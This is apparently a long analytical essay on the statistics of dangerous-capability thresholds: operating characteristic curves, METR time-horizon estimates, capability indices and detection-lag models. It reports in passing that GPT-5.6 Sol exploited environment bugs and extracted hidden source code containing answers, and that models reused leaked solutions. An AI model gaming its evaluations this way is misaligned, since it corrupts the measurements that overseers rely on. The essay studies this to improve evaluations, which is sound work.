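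In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the new threshold replaces two older ones, including the one about entry-level researchers. Anthropic also dropped its implied commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, and promised regular Risk Reports on its models. Under the earlier arrangement, Williams and Freund write, declaring a crossing could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare one. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July.

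Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, appeared in September and no longer lists the hard subset. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold because the company had not observed a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI, and because the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

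Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The announcement came in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based it on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is consistent with the September verdict, which was about a single model. The policy's threshold applies whether Anthropic observes the acceleration or only expects it.

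### What a curve can describe when people decide

A decision based on judgement also has a crossing curve in principle, since a group of reviewers would presumably declare a crossing more often for a more capable model. But nobody can calculate that curve from a formula, as they can for a cutoff of 211 successes in 420 attempts.

A developer can still draw a curve for any numerical screen that comes before the judgement. For the hard subset, the curve would show how often a model at each capability level avoids further review. This would help identify screens that clear capable models too easily, but it wouldn't show what reviewers decide about the models they examine.

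The survey also has a kind of operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of reaching the cutoff against the share of all staff who would say yes. The rule is that at least half of the participants must say yes. If 30% of all staff would say yes, four randomly chosen participants reach the cutoff 35% of the time and 18 reach it 6% of the time. Anthropic surveyed four people for Opus 4 and 18 for Opus 4.5, so the later survey was far less subject to chance. The curve's horizontal axis measures staff opinion, and converting it to capability would require knowing how often staff say yes about models that can do the job and about models that can't.

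Developers could measure this by giving separate groups of reviewers the same evidence about a model and seeing how often the groups agree, or by mixing in evidence about older models whose abilities are now well known. This would resemble studies of inspection error, in which researchers give inspectors items of known quality. But if no model has yet crossed a threshold, developers have no example above it to test reviewers on. They would have to use reviewers' records on lower thresholds instead, and reviewers might do worse on the higher one.

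A verdict based on expected progress is even harder to place on an operating characteristic curve, because its accuracy depends on forecasts about models that don't exist yet. If Anthropic stated a probability and a date for the acceleration it expects, outsiders could later compare a series of such forecasts with what happened.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by taking the protective action without waiting to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded it, whether or not the model had crossed AI R&D-4. As long as Anthropic keeps the promise, no such model will cross the threshold without getting a report, though some models that don't need reports will get them too. This works when the action is a small burden, but it would be much harder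 to justify for a long pause in development.

### How precisely other developers state their rules

Anthropic's hard-subset rule was unusually specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

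Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Many policies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause in development. No one can draw a crossing curve for rules this vague, because two people could apply them to the same results and reach different verdicts.

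The scores involve subjective judgement and cover only companies' written policies. Stelling and colleagues also published them before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Reading the policy alone can mislead, because the 42 tasks, the 10 runs and the cutoff appear in Anthropic's system cards. To complete the rule, Anthropic would have needed to add the success rates at which it wanted each verdict, the risks it accepted and the results for each task.

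## METR's task-length estimates as a threshold test

Every rule so far counts items or attempts that pass or fail. An inspector who measures each item, for example by recording the error in a meter's reading, can also use the size of each result. W. Allen Wallis, who directed the wartime research group at Columbia where Wald worked, helped develop plans based on measurements in the 1940s. The Department of Defense published tables of them as MIL-STD-414 in 1957, and the international counterpart, ISO 3951, followed in 1981.

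AI evaluators can also compare a measured quantity with a limit. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

### Plans for measured quantities

Suppose an item is defective if its measurement exceeds an upper limit U, and measurements in the lot follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation σ. If a fraction p of the items is defective, U lies $z_p$ standard deviations above the mean, where $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p.

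The inspector measures n items, calculates their mean $\bar x$, and accepts the lot if the mean lies at least k standard deviations below the limit:

$$\frac{U-\bar x}{\sigma}\ge k$$

The sample mean varies around μ with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the operating characteristic curve is

$$P_a(p)=\Phi\bigl(\sqrt n\,(z_p-k)\bigr)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Requiring acceptance with probability 1 − α at p0 and β at p1 gives two equations, and eliminating k from them gives the sample size:

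$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{z_{p_0}-z_{p_1}}\right)^2$$

For the European levels of 1% and 7% defective, with both risks at 5%, this gives 15 items and k = 1.90. The smallest pass/fail plan for those levels, (109, 3), needs 109 items.

| True fraction defective | Accepted by counting, (109, 3) | Accepted by measuring 15 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.6% | 95% |
| 2% | 82% | 72% |
| 3% | 59% | 47% |
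| 5% | 20% | 16% |
| 7% | 4.8% | 5% |

Counting discards most of the information in each item. A meter just inside the limit and a perfect meter both count as good, but a lot full of meters just inside the limit is much more likely to contain defective ones. If the inspector has to estimate σ from the sample, the required sample size rises by a factor of about $1+k^2/2$, to 42, which is still well below 109.

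The saving depends on the measurements following a bell curve, because the inspector infers the number of defective items from the mean without observing most of them. Suppose meters may over-read by at most 2%, and the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, so the plan accepts a lot if the sample mean is at most 1.05%. In one lot, 93% of the meters over-read by about 0.6%, and a fault makes the other 7% over-read by 2.2%. The errors can still have an overall standard deviation of 0.5 points, but their mean is only 0.71%. The measuring plan accepts this lot about 99% of the time, whereas it would accept a lot with the same share of defective meters and normally distributed errors 5% of the time. The counting plan still accepts it 4.8% of the time, because its curve doesn't depend on how the measurements are distributed.

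### How METR estimates a time horizon

The suite METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scored each attempt. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no valid human time, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

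The model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length t:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here β is a slope, not the consumer's risk, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives a 50% success rate when t = h. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These estimates imply a success rate of about 64% on tasks half as long as the 50% horizon and about 36% on tasks twice as long.

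The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

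METR estimates the margin of error with a bootstrap, which repeats the estimate many times on random samples of the original data. It resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts, to account for the correlation between attempts that Anthropic's averages don't show. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says the resulting 95% intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions.

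### A projection compared with 20 hours

In November 2025, METR used the horizon to judge whether OpenAI's next six months of development could be dangerous. The two dangers it considered were AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast and AI that can acquire resources and keep itself running without human help.

The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR projected it forward using the growth rate of earlier OpenAI models. To be cautious, it assumed that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model internally 60 days earlier, and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours was below what either danger would require.

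Twenty hours therefore works more like p0, a level at which METR should rarely declare a crossing, and is not the level of concern. To limit both risks, METR would also need a p1, the horizon at which it would nearly always want to declare a crossing.

METR treated a 20-hour time horizon as low risk for reasons that came from outside the test. A model with that horizon would still fail about half of 20-hour tasks, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Models also did worse in messy real situations than on the benchmark. For example, agents that solved hour-long coding problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

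METR could hardly have confirmed a horizon of 20 hours with this task suite. It scored a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real model had achieved on each task. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that seemed faulty.

### Three cutoffs for the same estimate

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 20 hours and the 95% interval spans a factor of two each way. The evaluator could declare a crossing in any of these cases:

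- The point estimate is above 20 hours.
- The one-sided 95% lower bound is above 20 hours, so the evidence for a crossing is strong.
- The one-sided 95% upper bound is above 20 hours, so the evidence hasn't ruled out a crossing.

Ratios become distances on a logarithmic scale. A factor of two is ln 2 = 0.693, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard error s is 0.693 / 1.96 = 0.354. If the log of the estimate follows a bell curve around the log of the true horizon H, and T is the threshold, the crossing curve is

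$$P(\text{crossed})=\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(H/T)}{s}-k\right)$$

with k = 0 for the point estimate, 1.645 for the lower bound and −1.645 for the upper bound. A model with a true horizon of 30 hours is 1.5 times the threshold, which is 0.405 / 0.354 = 1.15 standard errors above it. The evaluator declares a crossing 87% of the time with the point estimate, 31% with the lower bound and over 99% with the upper bound.

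| True horizon | Point estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2.5% | under 0.1% | 38% |
| 15 hours | 21% | 0.7% | 80% |
| 20 hours | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 30 hours | 87% | 31% | over 99% |
| 40 hours | 97.5% | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 60 hours | 99.9% | 93% | over 99.9% |

The lower-bound rule suits someone who wants proof before acting. It misses 69% of models with a true horizon of 30 hours, and detects 90% of crossings only when the true horizon reaches about 56 hours. The upper-bound rule misses at most 5% of models at the threshold, but raises a false alarm for 38% of models with a true horizon of half the threshold.

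Changing the cutoff moves the indifference zone but doesn't change the ratio between its ends. With both risks at 10%, p1 has to be about 2.5 times p0 under all three rules. The zone runs from 12.7 to 31.5 hours for the point estimate and from 7.1 to 17.6 hours for the upper bound. Only a smaller standard error, which mainly requires more tasks, reduces the ratio.

### The estimates of 2026

METR's intervals widened as models approached the end of its suite.

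| Model | Published | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Factor below and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | 2.2 and 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 and 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 and 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 2.3 and 3.5 |

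In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which included raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This tightened the intervals, but the next models soon exceeded the range of the new tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the figures for Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

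The verdict on Opus 4.6 would have depended on which estimate was compared with the threshold. With a 20-hour threshold, the result is "not crossed" using either the point estimate or the lower bound, but "crossed" using the one-sided upper bound of roughly 50 hours. METR's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes was for OpenAI's models in April, but this Anthropic model had almost reached that figure by February.

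When the interval extends a factor of five above and below the estimate, a test based on the point estimate would find a crossing for 69% of models whose true time horizon is 1.5 times the threshold and 20% of models whose true horizon is half the threshold. A test based on the upper bound would give false alarms for 79% of the models at half the threshold. With both error risks set at 10%, the indifference zone widens to a factor of about eight.

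For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's treatment of cheating mattered more than sampling error. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or broke a task's rules, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, while discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. With a 20-hour threshold, the result would be "not crossed" for the first point estimate and "crossed" for the other two, so the developer would have to decide how to count cheating before the test.

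METR nevertheless concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

On 20 November 2026, METR released a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes those capabilities as also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Such results matter for thresholds for automated AI research because a long horizon on tasks that a program can score may overstate what a model can do when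 success is a matter of judgement.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

The bootstrap accounts for which tasks METR happened to include, but not for a poor choice of curve. The time horizon therefore has the same weakness as a factory sampling plan that assumes a normal distribution.

A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. METR showed this with Opus 4.6, which occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better record on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A developer with a 10-hour threshold would have concluded that the actual model had crossed it but a strictly better model had not.

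Using other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on five public research tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR found that reasonable alternatives generally gave estimates inside the published intervals, but those intervals are so wide that two estimates within the same one can still lead to different verdicts.

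The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One rough correction reduced the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

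*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If horizons came out 2.3 times too long, the point-estimate rule in the 20-hour example would declare a crossing for 65% of models with a true horizon of 10 hours, instead of 2.5%. If they came out 2.3 times too short, it would declare a crossing for only 11% of models with a true horizon of 30 hours.

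Some of this error may cancel if experts choose the threshold by looking at what earlier models with known METR horizons could do, because the same distortion then affects both the threshold and the new estimate. It doesn't cancel if they base the threshold on how long a dangerous project would take a human team. Similarly, METR can compare two models more precisely than it can compare one model with a fixed number of hours, because both models are tested on the same tasks and so share much of the sampling error.

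Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal ratios of task length represent equal steps in capability. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold in the flat region would be a poor choice, because a slight improvement could move a model from well below it to well above it. Thresholds of many hours avoid that region, but few tasks are long enough to show whether difficulty keeps rising steadily there.

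In a January 2026 list of ways the measure is misread, a METR researcher who helped create it wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours (METR, 2026). He also warned that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks than for software tasks. A threshold in hours must therefore specify the kind of task as well as the success rate. A 50% success rate is a low standard for work where failures have serious consequences, but a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, close to the 299 trials needed to exclude a 1% failure rate.

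### Capability indices in factories

Manufacturers face the same choice of cutoff when they approve a production process by its capability index. "Capability" here means the ability to stay within specification. The usual index, $C_{pk}$, is the distance from the process mean to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations:

$$C_{pk}=\frac{\min(U-\mu,\ \mu-L)}{3\sigma}$$

Here U and L are the upper and lower specification limits. A common requirement is 1.33, which puts the nearer limit about four standard deviations from the mean. Many firms measure 20 to 50 parts, calculate the index and approve the process if the estimate reaches 1.33.

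Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, simulated this rule with samples of 20 to 200 parts. In large samples, a process exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of approval. Their results for 32 parts imply a chance of about 40%. This is probably because the index uses the worse of two sides, so any error in locating the centre of the process lowers it.

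They replace the fixed cutoff with one that includes a margin of k standard errors. Under their formula, a firm that wants only a 5% chance of approving a process at the limit needs an estimate of at least about 1.69 from 32 parts, or 1.46 from 200. The stricter rule also rejects more good processes. With 32 parts, a process whose true index is 1.67 passes the ordinary rule about 94% of the time but the stricter rule slightly less than half the time.

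The margin can come from the costs of the two errors instead of a chosen risk. In AI terms, suppose a missed crossing costs λ times as much as a false alarm, and q is the probability, given the test result, that the model has crossed. Declaring a crossing has an expected cost of 1 − q, and not declaring one has an expected cost of λq. Declaring is cheaper when

$$q>\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If the two errors are equally harmful, the evaluator declares a crossing when q exceeds 50%, which is the point-estimate rule. If a missed crossing is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cutoff for q is 5%, which is the upper-bound rule. The lower-bound rule is right only if a false alarm is 19 times as harmful as a missed crossing. Matching the rules to these cutoffs assumes that all horizons were equally plausible on the log scale before the test. Jiang and Yang suggest a ratio of 20 or more for safety-critical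 parts, where approving a bad process is the worse error.

They report that their rule reduces expected losses by more than 90% at such ratios, but this figure applies to a process exactly at 1.33. Their definitions class that process as capable, so approving it should incur no loss, yet the reported losses include a penalty for each approval. The comparison therefore favours the stricter rule. Their curves for processes on either side of the limit are a fairer comparison, and show that the rule reduces losses substantially just below 1.33 and can increase them slightly just above it.

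### An index for AI systems

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a capability index for AI products. For a system that must score above a limit, it is

$$\frac{\text{mean}-\text{limit}}{\text{mean}-\text{lower end of the 95\% interval}}$$

An index of 1 means the interval just touches the limit. They call a system unacceptable if its index is below 1 and excellent if it is above 2. They applied the method to a system that estimates free deck space on oil platforms, which had to be acceptably accurate on 70% of images, and to one that had to catch 98% of credit card fraud.

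Requiring an index of at least 1 is the lower-bound rule with a slightly stricter bound, since the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% below it. Unlike the factory index, this one grows with the amount of testing, because an interval shrinks as the sample grows, while $C_{pk}$ divides by the spread of individual parts, which doesn't depend on how many are measured. A system that scores 75% against a limit of 70% can therefore go from unacceptable to excellent without improving, since its index is about 0.6 with 100 test cases, 1.2 with 400 and 2.4 with 1,600.

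To clear a model of a dangerous capability, an evaluator would use the upper-limit version of the index, which divides the distance from the estimate up to the threshold by the distance from the estimate up to the top of the interval. On a log scale with a 20-hour threshold, the index is 2.6 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.3 for Opus 4.6. If the estimate for Opus 4.6 stayed at 12 hours, the evaluator would need about eleven times as many tasks of the same kind to raise its index to 1.

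## A model of when a suite of tests detects rising capability

Developers test successive models with suites of tasks that range from easy to very hard. As the models improve, a developer wants to know how far past a threshold a model is likely to be when a test first detects the crossing. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) derives a formula for this. The formula is a theoretical proposal that the paper illustrates with example numbers but does not fit to a real suite.

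### From test sensitivity to a crossing curve

Bova and colleagues place every test on a single severity scale, y, where higher levels mean more dangerous capabilities. A model has a true level, $y_t$, and fails every test above it. It may also fail tests below that level, because the tests are imperfect and can miss a capability the model has. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level the model demonstrates, which is a lower bound on its true level.

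The sensitivity function r(y) describes how well the suite covers each severity level. It is a rate per unit of severity, not a probability. At a sensitivity of 2, the tests that cover a tenth of a unit have about an 18% chance of showing that a capable model reaches that level.

To find the chance of detecting that a model has passed a threshold $y^*$, divide the range from $y^*$ to $y_t$ into thin slices of width du. The tests in the slice at level u reveal nothing with probability 1 − r(u)du. If the slices are independent, the chance that none of them reveals anything is the product of these terms, which approaches $\exp(-\int r(u)\,du)$ as the slices get thinner. The suite misses the crossing only in that case, so

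$$P(\text{detected})=1-\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

When the sensitivity is constant, the integral is the sensitivity multiplied by the distance above the threshold.

| Distance above threshold | Detected, sensitivity 2 | Detected, sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 63% | 22% |
| 1 unit | 86% | 39% |
| 2 units | 98% | 63% |
| 5 units | over 99.9% | 92% |

This curve is almost the same as the one for the rule that declares a crossing at any single success. That rule's curve, $1-(1-p)^n$, is close to $1-e^{-np}$ when p is small, and here the integral replaces np. A 95% chance of detection again requires a value of 3, which the integral reaches for a suite with a sensitivity of 2 when capability is 1.5 units above the threshold.

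Independence between slices is a strong assumption, because a poor choice of prompts or tools can weaken every test at once. Suppose the sensitivity is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5, depending on how well the evaluator's setup suits the model. The average is still 2, but the chance of detection one unit above the threshold falls from 86% to 68%.

Bova and colleagues also assume that a later model gets the same results as an earlier one on any test within the earlier model's ability, so only the newly relevant tests add information. If each model's results were independent, three successive models at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units above the threshold would all escape detection 0.2% of the time, compared with 5% under their assumption. Real suites probably fall between these cases, for the same reasons that repeated tests of one model are only partly independent.

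### How gaps lengthen the detection lag

The detection lag is the time between a crossing and its detection. If danger rises by one unit per time step and the sensitivity is constant, the average lag is one divided by the sensitivity, or half a step at a sensitivity of 2.

Bova and colleagues worked through examples on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. Their results match sensitivities of 2 for a good suite and 0.5 for a weak one. By level 10, the good suite has almost certainly detected the crossing, with an average lag of 0.5 steps. The weak suite misses the crossing 8% of the time, and its lag averages about 1.5 steps when it does detect it.

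They then reduced the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, to represent evaluators running out of resources for harder tests. The good suite misses the crossing 9% of the time and the weak one 41%. The weak suite's average lag appears to improve, to 1.27 steps, but only because the average excludes crossings the suite never detects. A developer who reports a lag should therefore also report the chance of a miss.

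The next table compares this decline with a complete gap in the middle of the good suite. The threshold is again at 5.

| True level | No gap | No tests from 5.5 to 6.5 | Sensitivity 0.1 above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 6 | 86% | 63% | 86% |
| 6.5 | 95% | 63% | 87% |
| 7 | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 91% |

The curve is flat across the gap because a more capable model has no additional tests to pass there. The gap raises the average lag from 0.50 steps to 0.87. A gap of the same width starting right at the threshold would add a full step, because the suite could not detect any crossing until the model reached the far side of the gap.

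Gaps at the top of a suite are worse because there are no harder tasks to make up for the missed detections. If the threshold were at 8 in the last column, the suite would miss 82% of crossings by level 10. METR's task suite had such a gap in early 2026. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of its tasks, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a maximum task length of 30 hours. An evaluator who used the highest demonstrated level could never use that suite to detect that a model had crossed a 40-hour threshold.

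Developers can allow for the lag by setting the alarm below the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes safety buffers measured in months or in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms. In the Bova model, at a sensitivity of 2, an alarm set 1.15 units below the threshold has a 90% chance of going off by the time an AI model reaches the threshold. It will often go off earlier, which is a false alarm if the developer takes it to mean that the AI model has already crossed the threshold.

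### Dividing effort between the frontier and the threshold

A suite also has to track progress below the threshold, so that a crossing doesn't come as a surprise. Bova and colleagues measure how well it does this by the estimator's bias, the average estimate minus the true level. They describe the bias as positive, but by their formula it is negative, because the estimate can't exceed the true level. With a sensitivity of 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it, the average estimate is 5.5 for a model at level 6 and only 6.4 for a model at level 10.

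In one of the simulations, competition between developers causes spending on new tests to fall quickly. For a while, the tests built early on keep the estimate accurate, and its bias even shrinks. The bias then becomes large just past the threshold, and the suite has little chance of detecting the crossing, so its early record is a very misleading basis for judging it.

Their simulations of building a suite led them to advise against concentrating all the testing effort on one range of levels. If evaluators test only just above the current estimate, the bias grows, because each underestimate leads them to aim the next tests too low. If they test only around a distant threshold, they may miss danger rising towards it, or discover too late that the threshold itself was too high. To see the tradeoff in the formula, suppose the last estimate was level 3, the threshold is at 5, and the budget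 allows a total of four units of sensitivity, such as a sensitivity of 2 across two levels.

| Levels tested | Some warning between 3 and 5 | Detects a model at 5.5 | Detects a model at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 to 6 | 0% | 86% | 98% |
| Half the effort on each range | 86% | 63% | 86% |

Bova and colleagues recommend a balance but don't give a ratio. The best split depends on how quickly danger is rising, which the tests are partly meant to measure. Bova and colleagues also warn that a developer who starts late has less time to build the tests and less information about what they should target.

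### A later simulation using METR's data

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) extended the work with data on METR's tasks. Its simulation projects models' abilities every three months from 2025 to 2030, assuming that their time horizon doubles about every seven months. The cost of running a task doubles when its length doubles. A full evaluation includes tasks that the model solves between 10% and 90% of the time. An evaluator who can't afford all of them drops the hardest first.

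The threshold was a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. Bova compared METR's curve-fitting method with a score that gives harder tasks more weight. The weighted score needed nearly the full budget to work well. With less, it detected the crossing late or not at all, because a model can't earn points on tasks that the evaluator has dropped. METR's method did not lag in this way, even after large budget cuts.

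Long tasks are so expensive that halving the budget removes only those longer than about half the previous maximum, and the remaining tasks can still be enough to estimate where the fitted curve crosses 50%. But the simulation favours METR's method, because it draws the models' successes from the same type of curve that the method fits. METR's real estimates depended heavily on the choice of curve and became unreliable above 16 hours, so the result doesn't show that the method could detect a 12-day horizon using much shorter tasks.

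*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) simulated the related problem of detecting a sudden acceleration in capabilities. Raising the noise in the data from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The method also produced false positives often enough that the researchers recommend it only for flagging cases to investigate.

### Why the original curve has no false alarms

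Sampling plans usually carry some producer's risk, but in the Bova model the chance of a false alarm is zero, because a model below the threshold fails every test above it. Engineers who inspect structures for cracks use curves with the same property. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) notes that commonly proposed curves give a zero chance of detection when there is no crack, although an inspection method may report a crack in sound material.

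AI tests can also produce false detections when answers leak. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. Anthropic drew its 42 hard tasks from that benchmark. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found three instances in which GPT-5 solved hacking challenges using solutions posted online. A grader that passes wrong answers can also produce false detections.

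An estimate based on the highest level demonstrated is especially vulnerable to invalid passes, because a single one can determine it. Suppose invalid passes occur at a rate of 0.05 per unit of severity on tests the model can't really do. With a threshold at 5 and tests up to level 10, a model just below the threshold has a 22% chance of being declared above it. Extending the suite to level 20 would raise that to 53%. Adding harder tests therefore makes this error more likely, an effect the original model leaves out.

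An evaluator could require two passes above the threshold instead of one, which is like raising the acceptance number from zero to one. In the suite that ends at level 10, this reduces the false alarm rate from 22% to 2.6%. But at a sensitivity of 2, the chance that valid passes alone reveal a model one unit above the threshold falls from 86% to 59%. Checking the passes by hand avoids that loss. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results, although some cheating could still escape notice.

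### Whether danger has a single scale

The formula requires tests that can be ranked in one order of severity. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor explained 79.4% of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores, which supports a common scale of general ability. The order is less clear among the strongest models. Across the software tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 ahead on six.

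These findings are compatible, because a general factor can separate weak models from strong ones even if two strong models have different specialties. Specialties matter for a threshold test because a model could have one severe capability while failing easier tests of another kind, and a suite that measured only general ability would not detect that capability. Separate scales for hacking, biology and AI research would help, but Bova and colleagues point out that the greatest risks may come from combinations of capabilities.

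The order in which the scale ranks models matters more than its unit. If evaluators stretch part of the scale to twice its length, sensitivity per unit halves in that part, but the chance of detecting a given model stays the same. Forecasting a lag in months is harder because it requires knowing how quickly models move along the scale.

### Measuring the sensitivity

Published pass rates don't give r(y) directly. Bova and colleagues considered evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and concluded that they couldn't convert the results into sensitivities. A low pass rate may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test fails to bring it out.

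Crack inspectors avoid this problem by testing their method on cracks of known size under realistic conditions and recording which ones it detects, as described in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026). According to *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026), studies with pass/fail results typically use 60 or more flaws. The customary target is a 90% chance of detection, shown with 95% confidence. At a single crack size, 29 detections in 29 independent inspections would meet this target, by the formula for zero-defect plans.

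AI evaluators can start by checking that someone with the relevant ability could pass each test. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) used reference solutions and other checks to examine 125 tasks that no model had honestly passed, and found that only 78 were credible evidence of difficulty. If the other 47 were all impossible to pass but were counted in the suite's nominal sensitivity of 2, its real sensitivity would be about 1.25. The chance of detection one unit above the threshold would be 71% instead of 86%. Evaluators can also submit an empty solution to check for the opposite fault, a test that passes without any work.

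A reference agent of known ability provides a similar check. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated scientific problems, an "oracle" agent succeeded on 97.8% of the basic problems and 91% to 94% of the harder ones. Those rates show the problems are solvable, but an ordinary model with enough ability might still fail if the evaluator prompts it poorly or gives it too little time.

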